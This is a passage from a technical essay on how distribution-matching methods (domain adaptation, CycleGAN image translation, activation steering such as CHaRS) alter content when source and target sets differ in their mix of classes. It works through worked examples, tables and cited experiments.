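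$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{src}}(h)} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h)} \ \ge\ d_{\text{labels}},$$

and a standard inequality between a sum of square roots and the square root of a sum turns this into a joint error of at least half the squared distance.

For mixes of 50/50 and 90/10, the average is 70/30. The three entropies are 0.881, 1 and 0.469, so the divergence is 0.147 and the bound is about 0.07. Counting gave 0.40. The gap is just as plain for other mixes:

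| Positive share, source and target | Counting bound | Jensen–Shannon bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 5% and 95% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 0% and 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With perfect alignment, the counting bound is always at least twice the Jensen–Shannon bound, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds the total variation distance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their Jensen–Shannon bound is not necessarily the tightest, but it is useful when alignment is imperfect. If 0 per cent of source labels and 10 per cent of target labels are positive, and the feature distributions have a total variation distance of 0.15, the counting bound may guarantee nothing, while the Jensen–Shannon bound can still be slightly above zero.

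They also extended the theorem to methods that use a separate function for each domain. Steering is one such method, because it changes the source activations and leaves the target activations alone. Both bounds depend on whether the results have the same distribution, not on how many functions there are.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in digit recognition. They trained DANN, the adversarial alignment method described earlier, on four pairings of three datasets: MNIST, USPS (handwritten digits from US mail) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The proportions of the ten digits differ across the three datasets.

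In all four cases, accuracy on the target rose for fewer than 10 iterations and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. Someone without target labels would have seen only the improvement and could not have known when to stop training.

In an appendix, they increased the imbalance in two experiments. In one, they removed 70 per cent of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS set. In the other, they kept only zeros and ones in both datasets and removed 70 per cent of the MNIST zeros. If the digits were originally equally common, either change would make the mixes differ by about 27 percentage points, so perfect alignment would force a joint error of at least 0.27. Averaged over five runs, the decline was steeper in these experiments.

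The pattern fits the theory. Early in training, alignment can bring the 3s of one dataset towards the 3s of the other. After that, the only way to match the distributions more closely is to place some digits among those of the wrong class. But neither set of experiments includes a run with equal proportions, and DANN can pair classes wrongly even when the proportions are equal. The steeper decline with more imbalance is better evidence that the difference in mix caused the decline.

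### Polite reviews that are 90 per cent favourable

Steering methods often match only a few statistics. Whether this protects them depends on which statistics they match, as the film reviews show. The source points are still (0, +1) and (0, −1), equally common. The target now has 90 per cent of its points at (3, +1) and 10 per cent at (3, −1). The later layers treat a review as favourable if its content coordinate is above zero. The right map still adds 3 to the style coordinate and leaves the content coordinate unchanged.

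The target's mean content is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0 for the source. The difference of means is (3, 0.8), and adding it moves content from −1 to −0.2 and from +1 to 1.8. Each review's content keeps its sign, but the unfavourable reviews are now only slightly negative.

The extra 0.8 is an instance of a general formula. Let $\mu_k$ be the mean source activation for content of kind k, and suppose that changing the style adds the same vector v to every kind. Then

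$$m_t - m_s = v + \sum_k (b_k - a_k)\,\mu_k.$$

The steering vector is the style change plus a weighted sum of content directions, and this sum is zero if the two sets have the same mix of content. Increasing the strength scales up both parts. At a strength above 1.25, the vector adds more than 1 to the content, and every unfavourable review becomes favourable.

Matching the variance as well makes matters worse. The target's content has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and so a standard deviation of 0.6, while the source's standard deviation is 1. The map on the content coordinate is therefore c → 0.8 + 0.6c. It sends +1 to 1.4 and moves every unfavourable review from −1 to 0.2, across zero. With a balanced source, unfavourable reviews cross zero when more than about 85 per cent of the target reviews are favourable.

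To turn a set of reviews that is half favourable into one that is 90 per cent favourable, any exact match has to relabel at least 80 per cent of the unfavourable reviews, or 40 per cent of all reviews. A function can't send one point to two places, so relabelling only some of the unfavourable reviews requires another coordinate that varies from review to review, as real activations have. Optimal transport relabels only the minimum 40 per cent in this example, but it can't relabel fewer and still match the distributions exactly.

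Real activations don't sit at exactly two values either. Suppose that in both sets the content coordinate is spread around +1 and −1 with a Gaussian standard deviation of 0.5, and that the exact match pairs content values by rank. The last two columns give the share of unfavourable source reviews that the later layers would treat as favourable:

| What the map matches | −1 goes to | +1 goes to | Misread, no spread | Misread, with spread |
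|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only (the right map) | −1 | +1 | 0% | 2% |
| Means | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0% | 34% |
| Means and variances | 0.2 | 1.4 | 100% | 61% |
| Whole distribution | +1 for 80%, −1 for 20% | +1 | 80% | 76% |

When the spread is included, matching each additional statistic does more harm. A researcher who picked the method that matches the target most closely would pick the most harmful one.

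The whole-distribution map would also pass every test for a match. The right map would correctly fail these tests because its output is 50 per cent favourable. The best possible classifier could distinguish the changed source reviews from real polite ones 70 per cent of the time by guessing "changed" for the unfavourable ones.

### Tumours that appear and disappear

Medical imaging provides a clear real example. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to convert FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans. They used synthetic scans from a public tumour dataset, which has the true T1 image for every FLAIR image. Half of the 1,700 image slices showed tumours, and they kept 300 slices for testing.

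For CycleGAN, they kept the source set at 50 per cent tumours and varied the target set from 0 to 100 per cent in eleven steps. They then used a separately trained classifier, in place of a doctor, to check the translated test images for tumours. The share of images classified as having a tumour rose with the share of tumours in the target set, whereas it would have stayed the same if translation had preserved the content. The model trained with no tumours in its target set removed them from the scans of sick patients, and the model trained with only tumour images in its target set added tumours to the scans of healthy patients.

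The classifier was only 80 per cent accurate, so its counts are rough. But the researchers also compared each translation with the true T1 image, and the example images show tumours gradually appearing and growing as their share in the target set rises. The dataset is artificial, and the mixes of 0 and 100 per cent are deliberately extreme. The intermediate mixes are more worrying, because a hospital could easily have somewhat more tumours in one archive of scans than in another.

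Two other models in the experiment were trained on pairs, so their source and target sets always had the same mix. One was a conditional GAN, which judges each translation together with its original. The other minimised the average pixel error, without matching a distribution. The conditional GAN's tumour counts were steadier than CycleGAN's, but its pixel errors still varied with the mix. The pixel-error model was the most consistent. It failed clearly only when it was trained without tumours and then tested on a scan that had one. When trained only on tumour images, it could still translate healthy scans, probably because most of a scan with a tumour shows healthy tissue.

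Some tumours shrank or grew in translation even where the classifier was correct for every model. Cohen and colleagues advise against using translated images for diagnosis without tools that verify the translation, but they don't object to using them as extra training data.

### Skies that turn into trees

The same thing happens with street scenes. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) examines the common task of making images from the video game Grand Theft Auto look like Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs. The game images contain more sky and the photographs contain more trees, so networks trained to match the photographs painted vegetation into parts of the sky.

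The result can look plausible. Jia and colleagues point out that the usual scores for image translation measure a statistical distance between the outputs and the target images, so this error improves the score. To score content instead, they took a network trained to label objects in real street photographs, ran it on each translated image, and compared its labels with the true labels for the original.

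Most standard safeguards don't prevent a network from turning sky into trees when the target set contains more trees. A cycle-consistent network can encode the information it needs to reverse the translation in details of the image too subtle to notice, so it can still turn the trees back into sky. Requiring the network to treat rotated or mirrored images consistently doesn't help either, because it can add trees to a mirrored sky in the same way.

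Jia and colleagues proposed penalizing a network when a small change to an input's features changes the content of its translation. This discourages the network from turning some patches of sky into trees while leaving similar patches alone. They tested the penalty on four tasks, three of which they made harder by selecting images so that the mixes of content differed. When translating label maps into street photographs, the share of correctly labelled pixels was 80.7 per cent, compared with 75.1 for the best earlier method. On the game images, the share was 67.2 per cent, compared with 66.3 for CycleGAN, but CycleGAN scored higher on a measure of how well the labelled regions overlap the true ones.

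These gains are modest because the networks still train to match the target, and a closer match requires converting more sky. A consistency penalty can therefore help only by making the match worse. It also does not prevent consistent errors. In the film reviews, for example, the map that matches means and variances gets every unfavourable review wrong in the same way.

### Sentiment in two dialects

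The most direct evidence about steering comes from Singh and colleagues, although they set out to study how a skewed dataset affects a classifier's fairness and whether steering removes the effect.

They used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with positive or negative sentiment inferred from emojis. Every subset they drew was split evenly by dialect and by sentiment, but the share of positive tweets within each dialect varied. They called this share p for African-American English, so the share for Standard American English had to be 1 − p. At p = 0.5, both dialects have the same mix of sentiment. At p = 0.95, 95 per cent of the African-American English tweets are positive and 95 per cent of the Standard American English tweets are negative.

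They took each tweet's activation from the last layer of Llama2-7b, moved the Standard American English activations towards the African-American English ones, and used a linear classifier to predict sentiment. Here dialect is the style and sentiment is the content. In the main text they report accuracies of 75.9 per cent without steering, 75.1 per cent with steering at p = 0.5, and 63.5 per cent at p = 0.95.

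Those three figures don't include the unsteered accuracy at p = 0.95, which we need to tell how much steering lowered accuracy. The appendix gives it in a table whose numbers differ in overall level from those in the main text but follow the same pattern. The last column below shows the highest accuracy possible by the counting argument if the match is exact and the test tweets have the same skew as the training tweets. The mixes differ by 2p − 1, and because the dialects are equally common, the overall error is half the joint error, so the ceiling is 1.5 − p.

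| p | Unsteered | Means matched | Means and covariances matched | Ceiling for an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 86.6% | 81.2% | 80.4% | 85% |
| 0.75 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% | 75% |
| 0.85 | 88.8% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55% |

Singh and colleagues describe the skew of their subsets but don't discuss the test tweets separately. The test tweets almost certainly share the skew, so the counting bound applies to them. A classifier trained on skewed data can use dialect as a clue to sentiment. If the test tweets had been balanced, relying on dialect would have caused errors, and accuracy should have fallen as p rose. In the unsteered column, accuracy instead rose by six points.

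At p = 0.95, the steered accuracy is about ten points above the ceiling, which was possible only because the match wasn't exact. The classifier must have predicted positive sentiment at least 19 percentage points more often in one dialect than in the other. An inexact match is unsurprising, because neither map matches the whole distribution. The researchers also applied the maps to the tweets that a small network identified as Standard American English, and the network won't have been right every time.

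Only part of the 26-point drop in accuracy at p = 0.95 is damage to content, because a map that changed only the dialect would also remove a clue the classifier uses. At p = 0.5, where dialect gives no clue, accuracy is about 84 per cent, which suggests how well the classifier can do from sentiment alone. By this rough estimate, losing the clue accounts for about 6 points of the drop, and moving sentiment along with dialect accounts for the other 20. In the units used for the film reviews, the difference of means at p = 0.95 adds 1.8 to the content of every tweet it moves, enough to move a tweet from −1 to 0.8.

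The fairness measure does not reflect this. The bias gap between the dialects, measured the same way as for the biographies, fell from 0.193 to 0.069 with matched means and to 0.086 with matched covariances. Singh and colleagues conclude that steering removed the effect of the skew and had a "similarly moderate influence" on accuracy with either map. That conclusion is reasonable at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.95 the steered classifier is wrong about more than a third of the tweets, on a task where guessing gets half of them right.

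### Balancing the sets, and where that stops working

If the relevant content is known and labelled, a simple remedy is to fit the map to sets with the same mix. One can discard examples until the proportions agree, or keep them all and weight them to match.

In the film reviews, the target becomes half favourable if each favourable polite review has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each unfavourable one has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted difference of means is then (3, 0), the intended map. Weighting the rude reviews instead, by 1.8 if favourable and 0.2 if unfavourable, makes the source 90 per cent favourable and gives the same vector.

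The second choice is usually better when the target is the more lopsided set, because putting large weights on a few examples reduces the effective sample size. By the usual measure, weighting 32 polite reviews to an even mix leaves the equivalent of about 12, while weighting 32 rude ones to a 90/10 mix leaves about 20. A lopsided common mix also rules out the flipping map F, which any sufficiently flexible method could find if the mix were exactly 50/50. However, the fit then depends mostly on favourable reviews, which matters if the change of style works differently for unfavourable ones. Weighting also can't help when one set completely lacks a kind of content, as in the example where the target set had no tumours.

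Often only one set has content labels, but methods for handling label shift in domain adaptation can estimate the mix in the other. *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture* (Fan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates label shift with scans of pneumonia patients. The pandemic made COVID-19 a much more common cause, but each type of pneumonia looked the same on a scan as before. The weight for each class is its share in the new domain divided by its share in the old one. To estimate the weights, one counts a classifier's errors on labelled data and uses them to correct its predictions on unlabelled data.

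For example, take a classifier that is right about 90 per cent of reviews of either kind. If it calls 82 per cent of the polite reviews favourable, the weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ relative to an evenly split labelled set satisfy

$$0.45\,w_+ + 0.05\,w_- = 0.82, \qquad 0.05\,w_+ + 0.45\,w_- = 0.18.$$

The solution is $w_+ = 1.8$ and $w_- = 0.2$, so 90 per cent of the polite reviews are favourable, not 82.

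The method assumes that features are distributed the same way within each label in both domains. This is false in steering because the two sets are chosen to differ in style, and style changes the activations. A classifier that reads activations may therefore make different errors on polite reviews than on rude ones. If it recognised only 60 per cent of the unfavourable polite reviews, the classifier would label 85 per cent of the polite set favourable, and the corrected estimate would be 94 per cent. Labelling a few dozen polite reviews by hand is a safer way to estimate the share of favourable ones.

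Content that nobody has thought to label is a harder problem. Balancing the reviews by opinion doesn't balance them by genre, length or the reviewer's age. If polite reviews are more often about documentaries, the steering vector will still contain a documentary direction. Balancing each property separately doesn't balance their combinations, and twenty yes-or-no properties have more than a million combinations, which no set of 32 sentences can cover. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests an additional loss that forces a network to reproduce the features a radiologist has marked. This protects a marked tumour, but Cohen and colleagues were also worried about disease that is in the scan but not in the labels, which no weighting scheme can correct for.

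## Matching within classes or clusters

Weighting the two sets evens out their proportions, but the map still matches the sets as wholes. A more direct fix is to match each kind of content separately, pairing favourable rude reviews with favourable polite ones and unfavourable with unfavourable. This rules out the flipping map F, because F puts favourable reviews where unfavourable ones belong. It also works when the two sets have different proportions of favourable reviews. If half the rude reviews and 90 per cent of the polite ones are favourable, the difference of means within each class is still (3, 0), the intended shift.

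In symbols, let Z be an input's features after any change and Y its class. The requirement is

$$P_{\text{src}}(Z \mid Y = y) = P_{\text{tgt}}(Z \mid Y = y) \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

In this section, conditional shift means a failure of this condition, that is, a change in the features given the label.

### Matching the classes or matching the whole

One might hope to add this requirement to the overall match as a safeguard. But when class proportions differ, no map can generally satisfy both, as Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, proved. Suppose the classes match, and let $Q_k$ be the common distribution of class k. If the class makes up a share $a_k$ of the source and $b_k$ of the target, the two overall distributions differ by

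$$\sum_k (a_k - b_k)\, Q_k.$$

The theorem assumes that the $Q_k$ are linearly independent, so such a sum is zero only if every coefficient is zero. The overall distributions then match only if the proportions are the same in both domains. Luo and Ren illustrate this with two classes split 60/40 in one domain and 40/60 in the other. Matching the classes leaves the overall distributions visibly different, and forcing those to match mixes up the classes.

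With two classes, the assumption only requires that their distributions differ. Luo and Ren defend it by noting that no classifier could separate classes that overlap completely. With three classes, different distributions are not enough. If the third class is an even blend of the other two, mixing the classes 40/40/20 or 30/30/40 gives the same overall distribution, even though all three classes differ. Such coincidences are probably rare in real activations.

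Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* that once the feature distributions match exactly within each class, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the overall feature distributions is at most the divergence between the class mixes. The two divergences are equal if the features reveal the class. In that case, a correct class-wise match between domains with 50/50 and 90/10 mixes should leave a divergence of 0.147, the value calculated earlier, for a classifier to detect.

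The application is counting people in photographs of crowds and cells in microscope images. The proportion of foreground to background helps indicate the count, since a denser crowd fills more of the picture. Matching the overall distributions would tend to erase this difference, so the method matches background with background and foreground with foreground.

### Generalized label shift

In domain adaptation, the learner has to match the classes without target labels. An early approach, the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), gives DANN's domain classifier every feature multiplied by every predicted class probability, instead of the features alone. With two classes and features (2, 5), the input is (2, 5, 0, 0) if the network assigns class 1 a probability of 1, and (0, 0, 2, 5) if it assigns class 2 a probability of 1. The domain classifier can thus compare features within each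 predicted class.

But matching these products also forces the network to predict each class at the same rate in both domains. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang et al., 2020) showed that the Jensen–Shannon lower bound on joint error therefore also applies to CDAN, with any number of classes.

They proposed aiming for the class-wise condition above, which they call generalized label shift. Ordinary label shift assumes that the inputs of each class look the same in both domains, which is false for drawings and photographs of the same objects. The generalized version asks only that some learned representation makes them look the same. If it does, then for any classifier h,

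$$\varepsilon_{\text{src}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h) \le 2 \max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\text{src}}[h \text{ is wrong} \mid Y = y].$$

If a class has the same feature distribution in both domains, h has the same error rate on it in both. Each domain's overall error rate is a weighted average of its class error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If h gets at most 4 per cent of any source class wrong, the joint error (the sum of the two domains' error rates) is at most 8 per cent, whatever the class proportions in each domain. Mapping every input to one point also matches the distributions within each class, but it makes the bound useless.

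The method aims for this without target labels. It weights each source example by class, using the weights from the label-shift correction described earlier, and matches the weighted source to the target. Solving for the weights exactly is unstable with limited data, so the method looks for the non-negative weights that best fit the equations. It updates them during training, averaging the new estimate with the old one after each pass through the data.

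The weights also matter to the classifier. Suppose a feature value occurs at the same rate in favourable and unfavourable reviews. In an evenly split domain, half the reviews with that value are favourable, but in a domain where 90 per cent of all reviews are favourable, 90 per cent of those with that value are too. Luo and Ren prove that no change to the features can remove this difference. If the classes are matched and the weights are correct, features and labels have the same joint distribution in both domains.

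The measured gains are large when the mixes differ. Tachet des Combes and colleagues discarded 70 per cent of the source examples from half of the classes and compared ordinary DANN with weighted versions. The figures are percentages of target inputs classified correctly:

| Task | No adaptation | DANN | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
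| Synthetic to real images | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Everyday objects | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

On the original datasets, whose class mixes are more alike, the weighted version gained only 1.2 to 2.7 points over DANN. In 100 further digit tasks with varying class mixes, it beat DANN every time, and the gain grew with the difference in mix. Weighted CDAN beat ordinary CDAN in 94 of these tasks. In the digit experiments, nearly all of the improvement over DANN came from weighting the match rather than the classifier's training.

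These accuracies are optimistic, because each is the best test result reached at any point in training, and choosing that point requires target labels. This choice was meant to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declined as training went on.

### What the weights can't settle

The guarantee requires the distributions to match within each class, but the method only matches the weighted source to the target as a whole. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that this is enough if the feature space divides into regions, one per class, and each region contains all the examples of its class from both domains. This assumes that the representation keeps each class together across domains, which is what was in doubt. The condition fails if the representation has put favourable book reviews among the unfavourable film reviews, and a learner without target labels can't tell whether that has happened.

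Estimated weights can even hide such a reversal. Suppose half of the labelled film reviews and 90 per cent of the unlabelled book reviews are favourable, and the representation swaps favourable and unfavourable book reviews. A classifier that is perfect on film reviews then calls 10 per cent of the book reviews favourable. The estimated weights are therefore 0.2 for favourable film reviews and 1.8 for unfavourable ones, which makes the weighted film set 10 per cent favourable. This weighted set can match the swapped book reviews exactly, even though the classifier gets every film review right and every book review wrong. A lopsided mix would have ruled out this reversal if it had been common to both sets or known in advance, but not when it is estimated from the network's own predictions.

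In a related result, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the weighted source matches the target under some set of weights, the estimation returns those weights. They present this as stability and acknowledge that the weights may still be wrong. In their digit experiment, the estimates moved steadily towards the true weights but didn't quite reach them.

### When the target labels are guesses

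Another way to match classes is to let the classifier guess the target labels and treat the guesses, called pseudo-labels, as real. Each round of training improves the match, and the classifier then guesses again using the improved match. If most of the first guesses are wrong, this loop reinforces the errors.

Suppose each of 100 book reviews has content +1 if it is favourable and −1 if it is not. Favourable film reviews lie at +1 and unfavourable ones at −1. The map can only multiply the content of every book review by the same number k. In each round, the method chooses the k that minimises the average squared distance between the book reviews and the film reviews of their guessed class. It then guesses again, labelling a book review favourable if its mapped content is positive. The best k is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, which leaves an average squared distance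 of 1 − k².

| | 40 wrong guesses at the start | 60 wrong guesses at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: k | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Round 1: loss | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Wrong guesses afterwards | 0 | 100 |
| Round 2: k | 1 | −1 |
| Round 2: loss | 0 | 0 |

The loss is the same in both columns at every step, so a researcher watching it could not tell which run ends with every label right and which with every label wrong. A more flexible map that could move each review separately would instead send every review to its guessed class in the first round, reach zero loss and keep all 60 errors.

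Pseudo-labels are popular because the loop can correct the wrong guesses when most guesses are right, as the first column shows. But with many classes, most guesses can be right overall while most guesses for one class are wrong. If a classifier mistakes most surgeons for nurses in the new domain, the matching will pull the surgeons' activations towards those of the nurses, even if the classifier recognises every other profession.

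Liang and colleagues guess which parts of a target image contain people or cells, and bound the effect of wrong guesses. If at most a share ε of the guesses in each domain is wrong, and the loss on one input lies between 0 and B, the total loss is off by at most 2Bε. The bound compares two losses for one fixed representation, so it doesn't limit how far training on wrong guesses can move the representation from the right one. The largest improvement they highlight, a fall in the average counting error from 216.3 to 90.5 on one shift between weather conditions, comes from a version that makes no guesses because it uses only labelled source images.

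### Right class, wrong individual

Correct labels on both sides would prevent all of these failures, but they wouldn't identify which target input corresponds to each source input. If a map matches every class, it will still do so after any rearrangement of the source inputs within their classes. A rude complaint about the sound in a war film could then be mapped to a polite complaint about the plot of a comedy, and the match within the class would remain perfect because both reviews are unfavourable.

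Labels reduce the number of possible pairings, but they determine the whole pairing only when every class has a single member. Two sets of 32 sentences can be paired in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. Two equal classes reduce this to (16!)², or about 4.4 × 10²⁶, and eight classes of four reduce it to about 1.1 × 10¹¹. A random pairing that respects the classes matches one sentence per class correctly on average, so two with two classes and eight with eight.

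### Clusters in place of classes

Steering data often has no content labels. CHaRS, a method from Abdullaev and colleagues, instead uses an algorithm to find groups in the data. They argue that one concept can take several forms in a network, so a single steering vector may work poorly for some inputs. The method has three steps.

1. Cluster each set. The k-means algorithm divides the source activations into K groups, and separately the target activations, so that activations in a group lie close to their group's mean. Call the source means $\mu_i$ and the target means $\nu_j$, and let $p_i$ and $q_j$ be the shares of each set that fall into each cluster.

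2. Pair the clusters. The method computes a coupling P between them by minimising

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\lVert \mu_i - \nu_j\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where row i must sum to $p_i$ and column j to $q_j$. The first sum is ordinary optimal transport. The second, the entropic term, rewards spreading a cluster over several partners. With a small λ each cluster goes mostly to a few near ones, and with a very large λ each goes to all of them in proportion to their size.

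3. Move each activation. Cluster i receives the shift from its own mean to the average of its partners' means:

$$D_i = \sum_j \frac{P_{ij}}{p_i}\,\nu_j - \mu_i.$$

An activation h then moves by a weighted mix of these shifts,

$$T(h) = h + \alpha \sum_i w_i(h)\, D_i,$$

where α is the strength. The weights $w_i(h)$ sum to 1 and are larger for big clusters and for clusters near h. With one cluster on each side, the method reduces to adding the difference of means.

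Distance determines both the clusters and their partners. The procedure does not check whether a cluster of toxic comments about football is matched to harmless comments about football. It will be if these happen to be the nearest partners overall and make up similar shares of the two sets. Each row and column must sum to its cluster's share, so when the mix of content differs between the sets, even a perfect clustering by content must send some comments to a cluster about something else.

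The film reviews show the effect when half of the source and 90 per cent of the target are favourable. With two clusters per side, k-means separates the opinions perfectly. The table gives the cluster shifts for three couplings:

| Coupling | Shift for favourable reviews | Shift for unfavourable reviews | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least movement | (3, 0) | (3, 1.6) | (3, 0.8) |
| Spread in proportion to size | (3, −0.2) | (3, 1.8) | (3, 0.8) |
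| Crossed as far as the sizes allow | (3, −0.4) | (3, 2) | (3, 0.8) |

No coupling gives the right shift, which is (3, 0) for both clusters. Under the coupling with the least movement, an unfavourable review that receives its own cluster's shift goes from −1 to 0.6, and the later layers treat it as favourable. The plain difference of means would have moved it to −0.2, on the correct side of zero, so dividing the data into meaningful clusters makes the result worse here.

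### Why the average shift never changes

The last column of the table is the difference of means in every row. Makarov proved in October 2026 that this always holds: if each shift counts in proportion to the size of its cluster, the average is the difference of means whatever the coupling. Writing out the average and using the column sums gives

$$\sum_i p_i D_i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i P_{ij}\Big)\nu_j - \sum_i p_i\mu_i = \sum_j q_j \nu_j - \sum_i p_i \mu_i = m_t - m_s.$$

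Therefore, if an unequal mix adds a content direction to the steering vector, the cluster shifts still contain that direction on average. The coupling affects only how it is divided among the clusters.

The identity also shows when clustering can matter at all. At strength 1, an activation h moves by

$$(m_t - m_s) + \sum_i \big(w_i(h) - p_i\big) D_i,$$

so a clustered map differs from the difference of means only where the weights $w_i(h)$ depart from the cluster sizes. Makarov measured this in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, with the default settings in the released CHaRS code. For a typical token, the weights differed from the cluster sizes by about 2 per cent in total variation. The default clusters consist of averages over whole texts, which lie close together and far from any single token. A token is therefore almost equally far from all of them and receives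 nearly the same mix of shifts as every other token.

### What clustering did to toxicity

Abdullaev and colleagues had reported clear gains over Linear-AcT, the method that fits each coordinate separately. They steered every layer and let each model continue 1,000 prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic, followed by accuracy on the MMLU exam questions:

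| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2.9, 53.0 | 0.7, 51.8 | 0.5, 50.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.8, 65.5 | 1.9, 64.6 | 1.2, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4, 74.3 | 1.8, 73.7 | 1.0, 73.4 |

The CHaRS paper reports that the method doesn't degrade general language ability relative to Linear-AcT, but CHaRS had slightly lower exam accuracy in all three models and slightly higher perplexity on Wikipedia text. On Gemma, the improvement in toxicity is one or two continuations in a thousand. The experiment also left out the most natural comparison, adding the difference of means at every layer.

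Makarov made that comparison with the released code, running eight tests that covered two models, two strengths, and both toxicity and perplexity. Makarov decided beforehand to count the methods as equivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval of their difference stayed within 10 per cent for toxicity and 2 per cent for perplexity. The methods met this criterion in all eight tests. When Makarov steered a single layer at strength 2, the two methods produced identical text for about half of the prompts. The tests didn't include Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where Abdullaev and colleagues had found their largest gains.

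Makarov then used the identity to design a variant that could differ from the difference of means. It clusters individual tokens instead of whole texts, uses 32 clusters, pairs each with only a few partners, and gives most of the weight to the clusters nearest a token. At strength 3, the difference of means removed 76–85 per cent of the toxicity. Over three random starts of the clustering, the variant left 37–39 per cent less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 51–61 per cent less on Granite. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the gain on Granite, but only one confirmed it on Gemma. The variant's text was less fluent than that of the difference of means at equal strength, but more fluent when the strength of the difference of means was set to reach the same toxicity.

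A control experiment casts doubt on whether treating tokens differently explains the lower toxicity. Makarov built another map from the same clusters and the same coupling, but spread the weight almost evenly over all clusters, regardless of size. This map moves every token by nearly the same vector, which differs from the difference of means by 15 to 18 per cent of its length. It left 30 per cent less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 29 per cent less on Granite. The selective variant did clearly better than this nearly constant map on Granite, but the two didn't differ significantly on Gemma at strength 3.

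The gain may therefore come partly, or on Gemma even mostly, from a better single vector. Makarov didn't try a constant vector equal to the variant's average shift, or other ways of pairing the same clusters, such as matching each with its nearest neighbour or a random partner. So we don't know what causes the gain, or whether optimal transport contributes to it at all.

The contents of the clusters give little reason to think that matching within them preserves a comment's topic. Most of the largest clusters contained function words and other frequent words, and those with the longest shifts contained profanity, slurs and garbled strings. The clusters grouped tokens largely by their role in the text, not by topic. Makarov's closest measure of content was the similarity between a continuation and its prompt. At equal toxicity, the variant scored slightly higher on this measure than the difference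 of means, but at equal strength it scored lower in three of four comparisons.

When Makarov kept the selective weights but used the entropic setting from the CHaRS code to spread each cluster over nearly all partners, the text at strength 3 collapsed into repeated fragments or drifted off topic. Makarov suggests an untested geometric explanation: such a coupling sends every cluster almost to the target mean, so each shift removes what distinguished its cluster. In the film reviews, it sends both opinions to a content of 0.8. The broken text also scored as less toxic, so a researcher who measured only toxicity would have preferred it.

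### Horses that become cars

Abdullaev and colleagues also used CHaRS to change the style of pictures made by the image generator FLUX.1. They showed pairs of images to 44 people, with one image steered with CHaRS and the other with Linear-AcT. For a sketch style, people judged the CHaRS image the better match to the style in 79 per cent of comparisons and more faithful to the caption in 63 per cent. For a cyberpunk style, the figures were 54 and 60 per cent.

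These results support the method over Linear-AcT, but they compare two altered images and don't show that either kept its content. In one published example, the caption is "A man standing in front of a few horses on the street", and cars replace the horses as the cyberpunk steering gets stronger. Abdullaev and colleagues count this as preserved meaning because both are means of transport. By the definition used here, the horses are content unless whoever fits the map decides they belong to the style. Someone who asked for a picture of horses would probably disagree with that decision.

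The data for this experiment could have been used to detect such changes. The source set was 512 captions, and the target set was the same captions with style words added, so every source caption had a known counterpart. CHaRS clusters the two sets separately and does not use these pairs.

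## Information that fixes the counterparts

Unpaired matching sometimes finds nearly all the right counterparts. The best-known case is vec2vec, a method for translating text embeddings between models. A text embedding is a single vector that a model computes for a whole text, with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. Each model has its own coordinates, so nobody can compare embeddings from two models directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained vec2vec without any text that both models had embedded. They were interested in security, because someone who stole a database of embeddings could translate them into a known model's space and work out what the documents said.

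If two distributions leave the pairing open, something else must have fixed it here.

### What vec2vec trains

Let F translate embeddings from one model's space to the other's, and G translate them back. Both go through a shared intermediate space. Training combines four losses:

- The adversarial loss trains classifiers to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and trains F and G to defeat them. It does the same in the intermediate space.
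- The reconstruction loss requires an embedding that enters the intermediate space and returns to its own model's space to come back unchanged.
- The cycle loss requires G(F(x)) to equal x, as in CycleGAN.
- The pairwise-geometry loss requires translation to keep the similarities between texts. For a batch of B embeddings it is

$$\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(x_i\cdot x_j - F(x_i)\cdot F(x_j)\big)^2.$$

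(The published formula compares one batch with translations of the other, whose texts are unrelated. This is presumably a slip.)

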